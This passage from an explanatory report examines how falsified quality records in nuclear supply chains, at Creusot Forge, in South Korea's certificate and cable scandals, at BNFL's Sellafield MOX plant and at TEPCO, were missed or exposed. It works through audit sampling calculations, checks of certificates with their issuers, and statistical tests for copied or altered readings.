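For Sizewell B, ONR first checked the lifetime records held by the licensee, and in June 2016 it reported finding no deficiencies in them (ONR, 2016). This gave it confidence, as did inspections of the reactor in service and third-party inspections during manufacture. But the licensee's records were the customer's copies, which would have contained the changed version of any result the forge altered before delivery. EDF then sent specialists to Le Creusot to compare every manufacturing file for the Sizewell forgings with its own records. ONR reviewed their work, judged it thorough, and sent its own specialists to check a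 sample at the forge. In November it reported that nothing they found challenged the reactor's continued safe operation.

Both Sizewell reviews had reassuring results, but only the second could have exposed an altered value.

The Hinkley Point C inspection took place in October and November 2017. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's Inspection of NNB GenCo Ltd.'s Supply Chain Management Arrangements* (2018) describes seven days of inspection by 11 inspectors at four sites: the forge, the construction site, and offices in Bristol and Paris. ONR chose to examine whether NNB GenCo, the EDF subsidiary that holds the site licence, managed its suppliers well enough to ensure quality. The inspectors looked at management systems and improvement plans. ONR's summary mentions no comparison of manufacturing files with delivered reports.

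ONR found good progress at the forge but rated the inspection amber, meaning some arrangements were below standard. It raised five formal issues, all about NNB GenCo's management. One was that NNB GenCo could not show how it had collected the lessons from the forge and passed them on to its other main contractors. ONR also found gaps in inspection and test plans, and confusion about who led on quality. It planned to track the issues until NNB GenCo resolved them, and expected that to happen before ONR decided on a major concrete pour later in 2018.

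The rating is weak evidence about whether any Hinkley Point record is false, because the inspectors were examining something else. Their finding about lessons still matters for a customer with many suppliers, because a thorough audit of one forge doesn't protect the customer from the same practice at another.

### How many files to open

Suppose that a share *p* of the files in an archive is falsified, and that an auditor who opens a falsified file recognises it with probability *d*. A file drawn at random then leads to a detection with probability *pd*, and to no detection with probability 1 − *pd*. If the auditor draws *n* files, the chance of missing every time is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

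1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

Areva found roughly 400 marked files among about 9,000, so *p* is about 4.4% if we assume the auditor should recognise every marked file. The values of *d* below are illustrative.

| Chance of recognising a falsified file (*d*) | Files needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection | Chance of a detection in 10 files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 134 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 673 | 4% |
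| 0.01 | 6,739 | 0.4% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0% |

If an auditor compares every test value in the manufacturing file with the delivered report, *d* should be close to 1 for altered values. An auditor who skims the manufacturing file to check that it is complete and signed might notice one alteration in ten. If the auditor reads only the delivered report, *d* is close to zero, because the report shows only the altered value.

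The value of *p* is rough. Areva later found similar deviations in unmarked files, which would make the true share higher and the necessary sample smaller, but some marked files contained only minor departures from internal rules. The formula also assumes independent draws. Auditors don't draw the same file twice, so their chances are slightly better than those in the table.

The selection has to be random too. If the supplier picks the files, *p* is the share of falsified files among those it offers, which may be zero. An audit can also exclude the falsified files by accident if it covers only work done after the falsification stopped, which at the forge seems to have been in 2012.

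Suppose an auditor opens 60 files and finds no falsification. If *d*, the chance that the auditor recognizes a falsified file, is 1, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.9% of the files are falsified. If *d* is 0.1, the same result is compatible with 49% of them being falsified. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the audit report gives the number of files but doesn't explain how the auditors examined them.

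### Why decades of checks found nothing

Comparing a small number of files would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. If inspectors had compared two randomly chosen manufacturing files with their delivered reports on each of 40 visits, they would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one marked file and seeing the difference. The visits took place, so the inspectors most likely did not make this comparison, or did so very rarely.

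Customers and third-party inspectors worked, as usual, from the papers the forge gave them. Auditors of the quality system asked whether the forge had procedures, trained its staff and recorded its non-conformities, and a forge can do all of this while withholding some results. These checks can find poor organisation, and several did, but none required anyone to look for a second record of the same test.

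The checks were also short on average. In its report for 2017, ASN counted 3,881 inspections of the manufacture of spare equipment for reactors in service, most of them by approved organisations under its supervision. The inspections took 4,404 person-days, a little over one each, and 999 of them covered design documents. An inspector with one day can witness a test or read a certificate, but has little time to go through a whole manufacturing file page by page.

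This explanation is partly inference. ASN asked Areva to analyze why its own checks had failed, and by July 2017 Areva had still not properly extended that analysis beyond the forge.

### Designing an audit that traces records

A customer who wants to check for altered results could proceed as follows.

1. Draw up the list of parts from the customer's own purchase and delivery records, so that the supplier cannot leave any out.
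2. Decide how small a share of falsified files the audit has to detect, and calculate the sample size from it with a cautious value of *d*.
3. Choose the files at random and name them to the supplier only when the auditors are standing in the archive.
4. Compare each test value, heat treatment and repair in the manufacturing file with the delivered report, and note anything that the rules require and the file lacks.
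5. If one file contains an unexplained difference, stop sampling and read all of them.

The customer can also measure *d*. Someone who is not on the audit team changes a value in each of ten copies of delivered reports and puts them among the auditors' papers. If the auditors flag only four of the ten, *d* is about 0.4 for that kind of change, and the sample has to grow accordingly.

A system audit can supplement the comparison but not replace it. It can show that quality staff report to production managers or that findings remain open for months, and both are reasons to draw a larger sample.

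Desbordes said in his evidence that tracing records cannot expose a deviation that staff never wrote down, because the internal file and the delivered report will agree. The only remedy he saw was to measure a statistically meaningful number of the parts themselves, which is a far bigger job than reading files.

Unannounced visits can help auditors find some of these unwritten faults. An auditor who arrives without warning can see whether a test is running at the time logged, and whether broken test pieces exist for yesterday's results. With notice, a works can put its best crew on the machine. Surprise matters less for old records. The marked files sat in the archive through years of inspections, and the forge had no need to hide them because nobody asked for them. An announced visit is enough for checking an archive, as long as the supplier does not know in advance which files the auditors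 will open. Daily debriefings, which the six-country team gave the forge, can reveal which records will interest the team next, so auditors should be careful with them.

EDF now makes some unannounced visits to suppliers' workshops and has an internal guide for them. In a 2025 letter about an inspection of the supplier ASO Next, ASNR judged EDF's arrangements suitable but open to improvement. ASNR recalls in another 2025 letter that ASN had earlier pressed EDF to monitor its suppliers much more effectively, partly because suspected fraud kept recurring. American practice relies more on notice. The NRC, the US regulator, reported in December 2025 that it judges its supplier inspection programme partly on how promptly it notifies suppliers of inspections. In the year to September 2025, it carried out 13 such inspections and cited suppliers for eight non-conformities.

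The NRC has also ended the fully remote audits it allowed during the Covid pandemic, and has warned companies against using them to approve new suppliers. The supplier chooses which pages to scan for a remote auditor, much as it chooses what to include in a report it delivers.

The scope of the 2015 audit explains its failure better than the fact that Areva had ordered it. An auditor who depends on the supplier for the next contract does have a motive to stay within the agreed scope and to word bad news gently. But Lloyd's Register Apave was also working for Areva in the second phase, when it found the marked files after ASN had pressed Areva to widen the scope. EDF and ASN, which did not depend on Areva for their income, had missed the alterations for years.

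So who sets an audit's scope seems to matter more than who pays for it, although the payer usually sets the scope. Even if the supplier pays, the purchase contract can give the customer the right to choose which files the auditors examine and to receive their report directly.

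## Checking certificates with the body that issued them

At Creusot Forge, the true test results were in the archive of the company that had changed them. Many nuclear certificates come from an outside laboratory or accreditation body, which normally keeps its own copy. A buyer can therefore check a certificate with the issuer, without going through the supplier. The buyer in South Korea can't have done this often, because suppliers there used forged certificates for about ten years before a tip-off exposed them.

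### Sixty certificates for 7,682 parts

The buyer was Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company that ran all 23 of South Korea's reactors. World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates* reports the government's announcement on 5 November 2012 that eight suppliers, reportedly seven Korean and one American, had forged about 60 quality certificates. The certificates covered 7,682 parts of some 230 types, including fuses, cooling fans and power switches, delivered between 2003 and 2012. The ministry called the parts non-critical.

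The case began with a tip from outside KHNP. Hobbs and colleagues date the tip to April 2012, while MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea's nuclear industry* gives 21 September. The September date fits better with an announcement in early November, and April may be a mix-up with the second case, in which the tip came in April 2013.

The parts were worth about $780,000 in total, or roughly $100 each, and 95% of them came from factories in Europe and the United States. Many may have been good industrial parts whose sellers wanted to avoid the cost or delay of certification. But because the certificates were forged, KHNP had no way of knowing which parts were good.

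Checking the certificates would have taken little work. Each one covered 128 parts on average, and KHNP accepted certificates from only twelve organisations worldwide. Most of the forgeries carried the name of a single overseas body, so one letter to that body listing the certificate numbers could have exposed most of them.

In December 2012 South Korea's state auditors found another 87 forged documents, from two firms. According to Deccan Herald's *Fake papers cleared N-plant parts in S Korea*, a source at KHNP said the documents guaranteed the raw materials used in parts such as pumps and cylinder heads for diesel engines. Asking the issuer about the finished pump's certificate would not have revealed the forgeries, because that certificate could be genuine. The buyer has to check separately each certificate that the final one relies on.

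### How the cable reports changed

The second case involved safety equipment, the control cables that carry signals between the control room and systems such as cooling. Each affected reactor had about 5 kilometres of them, according to Kim (2013) in The Korea Times. The cables have to keep working after a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a broken pipe fills the reactor building with hot steam. In the qualification test, a laboratory irradiates a sample of cable, because a cable in a real accident would already have absorbed some radiation, and then exposes it to accident conditions.

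The most detailed account comes from Philip Andrews-Speed, an energy researcher at the National University of Singapore, whom Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea's nuclear mafia* (2020) quotes at length. The cable's papers passed through five organisations:

1. **The cable maker.** In 2004 KHNP decided to buy this cable from a Korean company for the first time. JS Cable won the contract on condition that its cable met the standards, although it lacked the capability to make such cable. Davis (2014), in *South Korea nuclear power*, cites a newspaper report that JS Cable failed certification twice that year and then immediately made a sale worth 5.5 billion won, about $5 million.
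2. **The testing firm.** JS Cable hired Saehan TEP, a private Korean company. Saehan could not carry out the accident test, so it sent the samples on to a laboratory in Canada.
3. **The Canadian laboratory.** RCM Technologies tested six samples, and one passed. JS Cable sent six more, and two passed, but nobody had exposed those two to radiation first.
4. **The reviewing engineers.** KEPCO E&C, the state-financed company that designs Korean nuclear plants, had to verify the test report. It received the failing results. According to Andrews-Speed, KHNP then told it to make the results acceptable, and KEPCO E&C, Saehan and JS Cable agreed to change the reports so that every sample appeared to pass.
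5. **The buyer.** KHNP accepted the cable. Hobbs and colleagues date the first shipment to February 2008 and put JS Cable's income from the cable at roughly $18 million.

Hobbs and colleagues differ on one point, writing that the two improper samples also failed. But the regulator reported that the cable failed nine of 12 tests, and Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (2013) repeats that figure. That leaves three passes, as in Andrews-Speed's account, and only one of the three was valid.

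The Korean regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), first gave a simpler explanation. In May 2013 its chairman, Lee Un-chul, said that an employee of the Korean testing firm had altered the Canadian result (World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*). Prosecutors later also indicted officials of the design company on charges of taking bribes from the testing company to accept substandard parts, according to The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013). The indictments support the wider account of the reviewers' role. The claim that KHNP gave the instruction rests mainly on Andrews-Speed, though Hobbs and colleagues also write that KHNP managers reportedly took part.

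### Who should have asked the laboratory, and what

The natural time to check with the Canadian laboratory was step 4, when KEPCO E&C reviewed the report. An honest reviewer who received a report with 12 passes could have asked the laboratory for its own copy and seen nine failures. But KEPCO E&C already knew the real results, and by this account KHNP did too, so neither would have learned anything new by asking.

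The query therefore had to come from someone with no part in the deal, and the obvious candidate was the regulator. A single email to Canada at any time between the first shipment in 2008 and the tip-off in 2013 would have exposed the falsification, but the regulator had little reason to send one. According to Andrews-Speed, Korea's nuclear safety law did not address safety standards for parts until it was amended in 2014, and the state left KHNP to oversee its own supply chain.

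The wording of the query matters too. If the regulator had asked whether the laboratory had tested this cable and issued a report, the true answer would have been yes. If it had asked only about the two samples that passed in the second round, the laboratory could have confirmed them as well. A useful query asks for four things:

- the laboratory's own copy of the full report, to compare with the supplier's copy page by page
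- the number of samples it tested under the order, and the result for each
- how each sample was prepared, and by whom
- whether it tested the same product for anyone else or at any other time.

The person asking should also find the laboratory's address independently, since a forger can print any telephone number on a letterhead.

### Checking every document

After the cable case, the Korean authorities set out to check all the certificates. In August 2013, The New York Times reported that investigators were working through more than 120,000 of them. The government announced the results in October. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* gives rounded figures, and The Korea Herald gives more exact ones for the operating reactors. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), which provides the regulator's technical expertise, published its own count, and WISE (2019)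 gives the breakdown.

| Reactors | Documents checked | Forged, according to the government | Falsified test reports, according to KINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 operating reactors | 22,712 | 277 | 247 (replacement parts, all 23 reactors) |
| Three suspended reactors and five under construction | 218,000 | 2,010 | 1,867 (944 and 923) |
| Total | About 240,700 | 2,287 | 2,114 |

The eight newer units had nearly ten times as many documents as the other 20. A new plant needs documents for almost everything in it, whereas the search of the operating reactors covered ten years in which an older plant mostly bought replacement parts.

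The two totals differ by 173. This may be partly because KINS separately counted equipment qualification documents, which show that equipment can withstand an earthquake or accident conditions. It found 62 falsified ones from 1996 to 2012, and adding them brings its total to 2,176, within 5% of the government's. The remaining 111 could be documents that the government counted as forged and KINS as unverifiable. The two counts agree on the scale of the problem and on where most of the forgeries were.

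About 1% of the documents were forged. Hobbs and colleagues put the rate at 2.3% for qualification documents, which cover how equipment would behave in an emergency. That rate implies that there were about 2,700 qualification documents in total. The forged ones include altered earthquake tests for six items, among them an air cleaning unit and a duct heater.

KHNP could have discovered the problem with far less work by checking a sample. By the sampling formula used for the forge's archive, asking issuers about 245 randomly chosen certificates from the operating reactors would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery, if every query got a clear answer. But a sample would have missed most of the other forgeries and left the parts they covered in the plants.

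### When nobody can confirm a certificate

Some queries get no clear answer. A laboratory may have shut down or thrown away its old files, or its records may not show which product it tested. KINS could not verify 3,461 reports (3,408 test reports and 53 qualification reports), about 1.6 times the number it found to be falsified.

Hobbs and colleagues report that if investigators could prove a forgery, KHNP immediately replaced or retested the part. The Korean authorities assumed that untraceable certificates were false. Under this rule, the operator has to deal with a part even if investigators cannot prove that anyone lied.

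Many of those 3,461 documents were probably genuine. A supplier whose laboratory went bankrupt in 2008 did nothing wrong, but under the rule its parts came under the same suspicion as a forger's. Accepting certificates that nobody could confirm would be worse, because a forger would only need to use the name of a laboratory that no longer existed. The rule also gives buyers a reason to confirm certificates on delivery, while the issuer still has its records.

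An inspector should report "confirmed", "forged" and "unverifiable" certificates separately, even if the last two lead to the same treatment. Counting unverifiable certificates as forged will overstate the amount of fraud, and leaving them out will understate the number of parts that need attention.

### Shutdowns, prosecutions and reforms

In the 2012 case, KHNP took two reactors at Yonggwang (now called Hanbit) offline to replace the parts and restarted them in January 2013. The cables caused more disruption. The NSSC ordered two reactors shut down, kept a third offline after maintenance and refused to let a newly built fourth start up. Ten of the country's 23 reactors were then offline for various reasons. The government expected summer demand of 79,000 megawatts and capacity of only about 77,000, and considered rolling blackouts. The NSSC expected the recabling to take about four months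 but did not allow restarts until January 2014. Two more reactors under construction had the same cable, and World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* reports that replacing it would delay them by up to a year.

By October 2013, KHNP had replaced 90% of the parts that had false test results at the operating reactors, and the government had ordered recertification of the rest. Prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice president of its parent company, KEPCO. MIT Technology Review reports that courts eventually sentenced 68 people to a total of 253 years in prison. These figures cover bribery and collusion as well as forgery, so they don't show how many people altered a document.

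The NSSC set up a nuclear safety ombudsman to whom anyone can report misconduct anonymously. This was a sensible response because both cases had started with a tip-off, but it still depends on an insider deciding to speak. The revised law gave the NSSC more powers and placed new reporting duties on everyone in the supply chain. The Energy Ministry promised more transparent purchasing and planned to bar retired officials of public energy companies from working for those companies' subcontractors for three years.

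Transparent purchasing should cover how a certificate reaches the buyer. In the cable case, the laboratory sent its results to the firm that had hired it, and they reached the buyer through companies that wanted the sale. A purchase contract can require the laboratory to send its report directly to the buyer and the regulator at the same time as it sends it to the supplier. The regulator's copy is essential because in this case the buyer was allegedly part of the fraud. The laboratory's version can then be compared with the supplier's even if nobody suspects fraud.

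### What the issuer's answer can miss

Checking a certificate with its issuer fails if the issuer took part in the fraud. Saehan was a testing firm, and it would presumably have confirmed the altered report if asked. The buyer has to ask the laboratory that ran the test, which means finding out whether the firm named on the cover subcontracted it. If that laboratory is also dishonest, the buyer needs another one to retest the part.

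The samples are another weak point, because a laboratory can report honestly on whatever it is sent, as the Canadian one apparently did with the two cables that had skipped the radiation step. A supplier could go further and send a competitor's better cable. The certificate would then be genuine and its numbers correct, but it would describe a different product. To prevent this, someone independent of the supplier has to cut the samples from the cable that the buyer will receive, seal them and supervise their preparation.

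A genuine certificate can also be out of date. Kim Min-kyu, a former sales manager at the Korean manufacturer Hyosung, told MIT Technology Review that in May 2014 he oversaw the delivery of 11 transformers to the Hanul plant and found that nobody had renewed their safety licences. The transformers were installed in two reactors anyway. If someone had asked the issuer only whether it had granted the licences, it would have said yes. Kim also said that a KHNP procurement manager spotted a clumsy forgery in a bidding document and angrily told him to do it again properly. A buyer who wanted a better forgery would not have asked the issuer to verify the document.

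Finally, the certificate may be valid even though the part is counterfeit. In October 2025 a member of parliament released KHNP data showing 718 counterfeit bearings at four nuclear plants, about a quarter of all bearings in the highest safety grade (The Asia Business Daily's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit*). KHNP's inspections had covered little beyond dimensions and materials. Staff discovered the counterfeits only when they investigated why equipment was running at abnormal temperatures. If a counterfeiter copies the serial number and certificate of a real bearing, the manufacturer will confirm both. The buyer should also ask the manufacturer who bought that bearing, and test the performance of some of the delivered bearings before installing them.

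## Testing recorded numbers for copying and invention

Asking an issuer to confirm a record is little help if the issuer falsified it. A reader who has many records from the same source can still compare their numbers. People who skip a measurement tend to copy old values or make up new ones, and both leave patterns. In 1999 a worker at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, noticed one such pattern in the fuel records of British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned company that ran the site.

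### The diameter check at Sellafield

BNFL's MOX Demonstration Facility made pellets of mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. The pellets were about a centimetre wide and went into metal tubes to make fuel rods. A pellet that is too large won't fit, and one that is too small can move around and let the tube collapse. Kansai Electric, which planned to use the fuel in reactors 3 and 4 at its Takahama plant in Japan, allowed a deviation of 0.0125 millimetres either way.

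POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, an April 2000 briefing from the British parliament's science office, draws on the February 2000 report by the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), Britain's nuclear regulator at the time. The briefing describes three checks. A laser gauge measured the diameter of every pellet at three points, and the plant rejected any of the wrong size. Workers then inspected the remaining pellets by eye. Finally, they measured about 5% of the pellets again and typed the readings into a spreadsheet. Staff falsified the readings from this last check, which the customer had specified as an extra.

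Each batch, called a lot, held 3,000 to 4,000 pellets, of which workers sampled 200. These figures come from *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) by Green Action, a Kyoto campaign group that had gone to court to stop Kansai using the fuel. The environmental news site edie reported about 600 measurements on each data sheet, which fits three readings for each of 200 pellets.

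*The Misuse of Spreadsheets in the Nuclear Fuel Industry* describes how workers could avoid the measuring by copying an old spreadsheet and changing the lot and batch numbers. The NII could not establish a motive, but according to Nuclear Engineering International it pointed to the tedium of the job, the poor design of the workplace and how easily staff could manipulate the data logging. The instruction manual also called the sample check an "additional inspection", wording that Kansai later criticised as misleading. Four of the five shifts were involved to some extent.

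Kansai's contractor, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had nearly found the weakness in 1995. Its inspectors noticed that BNFL had not automated the sample readings, and BNFL replied that plutonium contamination made automation impossible. Mitsubishi also found that the plant could not keep the variation in diameter small enough. It told Kansai, which, according to Green Action, took no further action.

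### How the copying came to light

On 20 August 1999, a member of the plant's quality control team noticed similarities between the data for successive lots. Hansard (2001), the official record of the British parliament, adds that this person was an agency contractor whom BNFL later hired. Plant managers learned of the similarities on 25 August. On 3 September, one process worker admitted falsifying data, and another said he had known about it.

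BNFL informed the NII a week later, on the day The Independent, a British newspaper, told the company it was about to publish the story. It is therefore hard to say how soon BNFL would have reported the falsification without the newspaper.

Further checks found more affected lots. The Independent later reported that Kansai had found 22 falsified lots among the 193 in a second consignment, which was still at Sellafield. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet that summarised the NII's report, puts the total at 31 lots and dates the practice back to 1996. The higher figure may include later discoveries, fuel already in Japan or fuel for other customers.

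One German lot from 1996 shows how such copying can start. Someone accidentally deleted acceptable readings from a computer, and staff replaced them with readings from an earlier lot, according to a ministerial answer of March 2000 in Hansard (2000). The staff may not have thought of this as fraud, since the pellets had already passed, but they knowingly recorded another lot's readings as belonging to this one.

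### What BNFL told its customer

BNFL faxed Mitsubishi about the falsification on 11 September, and Mitsubishi told Kansai on 13 September, according to The Japan Times' *Chronology of MOX falsification* (2000). The first shipment, eight fuel assemblies for Takahama 4, was then at sea. BNFL had told the NII on 10 September that it was investigating whether the problem also affected fuel it had already dispatched (Hansard, answer of 25 January 2000). BNFL was more confident in public. When the ships reached Japan, Nuclear Engineering International reported that none of the fuel on board was affected. In *BNFL starts again*, the same magazine reported that a completed investigation had confirmed this.

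In September, Green Action and Greenpeace released an analysis by Hidiyuki Koyama, a professor in Osaka, that questioned the data for the shipped fuel (Greenpeace's *BNFL faces collapse as Japanese refuse to accept plutonium fuel* (1999)). On 21 September, the NII told the Japanese embassy in London in a letter that some of these readings looked "unusual". On 8 November, it confirmed that two assemblies in Japan contained pellets with suspect data.

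Kansai kept insisting that nobody had falsified the data, even after campaigners pointed out statistical anomalies, according to The Japan Times' *Kepco may cut off MOX supplier* (1999). This changed in mid-December, when BNFL's internal investigation found another irregular lot. On 16 December the NII told the Japanese industry ministry that the problem now affected four of the eight assemblies. Kansai withdrew its application to use the fuel (Nuclear Engineering International's *Kansai cancels MOX burning*). BNFL's admission came two days before a court was due to rule on the campaigners' case.

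Even then, a BNFL spokesman told edie that the newly found duplicates were not another example of falsification. The following March, Kansai admitted that it had made no rigorous check of its own and had trusted BNFL too much (The Japan Times' *MOX OK with Kepco, scandal or no* (2000)).

The NII ran a statistical test on all 392 lots intended for Takahama but missed the extra lot, P814. Green Action quotes the NII's explanation that someone had copied a large block of one spreadsheet into a different place in another, which the test could not detect. The NII maintained that this did not invalidate its analysis. The lots it identified remain suspect, but because the test missed P814, it could not show that the other lots were clean.

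### How many matches chance produces

Before accusing anyone of copying, an inspector needs to know how often honest records match by chance. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that workers record diameters in steps of a thousandth of a millimetre, and that honest readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three steps. The difference between two independent readings then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.24 steps. The chance that the difference is zero is about:

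1 / (4.24 × √(2π)) = 0.094

So two readings agree about 9.4% of the time. If the readings are independent, the chance that ten pairs in a row agree is 0.094¹⁰, or about 5 in 100 billion.

A factory with 1,000 lots has 499,500 pairs of lots. In lots of 200 readings, a run of ten matching readings can start at 191 positions, which makes about 95 million comparisons. Multiplying this by the chance of a match gives an expected 0.005 coincidental runs in the whole archive. On these assumptions, a single run of ten would be strong evidence of copying.

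This calculation compares the first reading in one lot with the first in another, the second with the second, and so on, so it would miss a block pasted in a different place, as in P814. To find such a block, the inspector has to compare every starting position in one lot with every starting position in the other. That makes about 18 billion comparisons, enough for chance alone to produce about one run of ten matches. Requiring 12 matches in a row brings the expected number of chance runs back below 0.01.

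The larger problem is that real readings are rarely independent. Three readings from one pellet will be similar, and readings from pellets ground one after another may be too. Suppose the overall standard deviation is still three steps, but any ten neighbouring readings vary by only one step around a level that drifts slowly. Two readings picked at random still agree 9.4% of the time. When two lots are at the same level, however, their readings agree 27% of the time, and the chance of ten agreeing in a row is about 2 in a million. After allowing for how often the levels coincide, we would expect the matching-position search to find about 24 chance runs instead of 0.005, and an inspector who relied on the simpler formula would wrongly suspect those pairs of lots.

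Measuring the rate of chance matches is therefore safer than calculating it. At Sellafield, the laser gauge's automatic readings could have served as a control, because nobody typed them. If the longest match between any two lots in the automatic data, recorded to the same precision as the typed data, were 14 readings, only longer matches in the typed data would deserve attention. A copied spreadsheet would still stand out, since it can match in all 600 readings.

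Comparing each lot only with the one before it takes far less work, and it is roughly how the quality control worker noticed the problem. It works if people copy the most recent file, but not if they reuse one good spreadsheet for months. With a computer, there is little reason not to compare every pair.

A long match between two lots shows that at least one of them lacks readings of its own, but not which one or why. Software can save the same data under two lot numbers, or someone may have given one batch of pellets two numbers by mistake. POST notes that Cogema, a French competitor of BNFL, reported a software fault in its own sample checks of MOX pellets. An inspector should ask for file dates, the gauge's log and the shift roster before deciding that someone cheated.

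Invented readings need a different test, because people who make up numbers tend to avoid repeating themselves. In 200 independent readings like those in the example, about 19 should equal the reading before them, give or take four. A sheet with only five such repeats would look suspicious. An instrument that alternates between two measuring positions could also produce too few repeats, so the inspector has to know how workers took the readings. Drift would produce more repeats, because it makes neighbouring readings more alike.

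### Comparing two measurements of the same pellets

In a later test, Kansai compared the distribution of each lot's sample readings with that of the laser gauge's readings for all the pellets in the lot. The two should look similar if workers really measured a random sample. Kansai picked out 16 lots with especially large differences. In some, the overall shape was different. In others, the sample was more widely spread than the full lot or had peaks that the full data lacked.

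This test can expose invented readings that don't resemble those of any other lot, which a search for duplicates would miss. It can also raise false alarms. Green Action reports that BNFL and its customers had agreed in 1995 to take all three automatic measurements within two millimetres of the middle of a 13-millimetre pellet. If the ends were wider or narrower than the middle, honest sample measurements taken along the whole length would differ from the automatic ones. The NII also said that the two checks could give different results for several reasons.

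The 16 lots were therefore a reason to investigate. According to Green Action, Kansai reported that the investigation found that when a sampled pellet was out of specification, staff turned it 90 degrees to get a reading that passed. Staff were choosing among real measurements, so a search for copied numbers would not catch this.

Greenpeace's *Eight key issues which the NII report on Japanese MOX fuel* (2000) lists seven lots that passed the automatic laser gauge check and then failed the sample check. These failures suggest that the sample check could find faults that the gauge missed, at least when workers carried it out. They are some evidence against BNFL's claim that the sample check was unnecessary because the gauge had already measured every pellet.

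### Values moved just inside a limit

Someone with a failing result may change only that result, so the sheet won't match any other. But if they pick the nearest acceptable value each time, too many results will fall just inside the limit and too few just outside it.

Two Japanese steel companies had altered results to meet specifications. In October 2017 Kobe Steel announced that staff had rewritten inspection data, including strengths and dimensions, for aluminium and copper products. Its own quality checks had uncovered the practice that summer. The first announcement covered about 200 customers, but by March 2018 the company had counted more than 600 and traced the practice at some sites back to the 1970s. The Kobe Steel group had not properly checked the dimensions of pipes that Tokyo Electric Power received for its Fukushima Daini nuclear plant, but Tokyo Electric Power had not installed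 them. Kansai and Kyushu Electric postponed reactor restarts by about two months while they checked for affected parts.

In May 2022, reportedly after an employee raised the matter internally, Japan Steel Works announced that a subsidiary in Muroran had falsified inspection results since at least 1998. The products included rotor shafts for turbines and retaining rings for generators. Nuclear power stations use both, so the announcement was also relevant to their operators.

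The table shows what a pile-up could look like in a hypothetical batch of 1,000 machined parts. Each part's diameter may exceed its target by at most 12 thousandths of a millimetre.

| Thousandths of a millimetre over target | Honest first readings | Someone rewrites most failing readings | Workers regrind every failing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| 9–10 | 64 | 64 | 89 |
| 11–12 (just inside the limit) | 49 | 133 | 119 |
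| 13–14 (just outside) | 36 | 5 | 0 |
| 15–16 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 or more | 35 | 3 | 0 |

In the honest readings, the counts fall smoothly past the limit, because the limit doesn't affect the grinding. In the rewritten readings, the counts jump from 64 to 133 and then drop to 5. But honest regrinding produces almost the same pattern. Workers take a little metal off each oversized part and stop as soon as it passes, so most of those parts finish just inside the limit. Sellafield also ground its pellets, so a cluster near the upper limit would not have been enough to show fraud there.

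Rounding can also cause a pile-up. If the limit is 12 over target, a part that is 12.4 over is recorded as 12 and passes. Some people favour round numbers, which creates a peak at the limit if the limit is round, but there should then be similar peaks at other round numbers. A manufacturer may also aim close to a limit on purpose, for example to save an expensive alloying metal, but that normally shifts the whole curve and leaves some failures beyond the limit.

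The best way to tell rewriting from regrinding is to measure some parts again. Of the 133 parts just inside the limit in the rewritten column, 84 are really too large. An inspector who remeasures five of them at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one oversized part. In the reworked batch, all five would pass. If the parts are no longer available, the inspector can check the machine log for a record of the regrinding and ask for the original failing measurements.

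Campaigners said they had found this kind of "squeezing in" at Sellafield. Greenpeace wrote that some of the patterns had less than a 0.1% chance of arising without falsification. But the shipped fuel came from about 204 lots. Testing each lot for five kinds of oddity would take 1,020 tests, and about one of them would produce a result that rare by chance. The campaigners were right that the shipped fuel had false records, but the copied data in P814 are much stronger evidence of this than the squeezing.

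A threshold test also misses results that were changed to pass by a wide margin. The altered impact results for Gravelines 5, for example, were too far above the required 60 joules to look odd.

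## Acting on a report from an insider

Statistical tests cannot reveal a crack that staff found and left out of the report, and outsiders usually learn of it only from someone who was there. Both Korean cases began with such a tip-off. Whoever receives a tip-off has to confirm it with other evidence without letting the company work out who gave it.

Japan's industry ministry handled one such report poorly. In July 2000 an inspector employed by General Electric (GE) wrote to the ministry about concealed cracks at a reactor owned by Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the country's largest utility. The public did not learn of this until 29 August 2002, almost 26 months later, when there were 29 suspect cases.

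### What TEPCO hid

TEPCO ran 17 reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plants. In these reactors, a stainless steel cylinder called the core shroud surrounds the fuel and guides the cooling water. A steam dryer above it removes droplets from the steam. After defects appeared in GE-designed reactors elsewhere, Japanese operators agreed with the regulator to inspect such parts voluntarily. TEPCO hired GE to do the inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

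TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)* goes through all 29 cases. The company admitted to inappropriate actions in 16 of them, at 11 reactors. Nine of the 16 concerned core shrouds.

| Method | Example from TEPCO's list |
|---|---|
| Two versions of one report | At six reactors, the English report mentioned shroud cracks and the Japanese one did not. |
| False discovery date | Staff found cracks in a jet pump pipe at Fukushima Daiichi 1 in September 1996 and reported them as a discovery of November. |
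| Undeclared repair | Welders repaired three cracks in the same reactor's steam dryer under water, and TEPCO had no record of it. |
| Disguised repair | Someone painted four clamps on a cracked cooling-spray pipe black so that nobody would notice them. |
| Changed contractor data | TEPCO asked a manufacturer to revise its data on a cracked instrument housing, then altered the data again to hide the revision. |

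TEPCO gave a false discovery date in five of the cases. Even when the company admitted a crack, the false date concealed how long the reactor had run with a known defect. The crack in the spray pipe dated from 1993, but TEPCO reported it in 1999.

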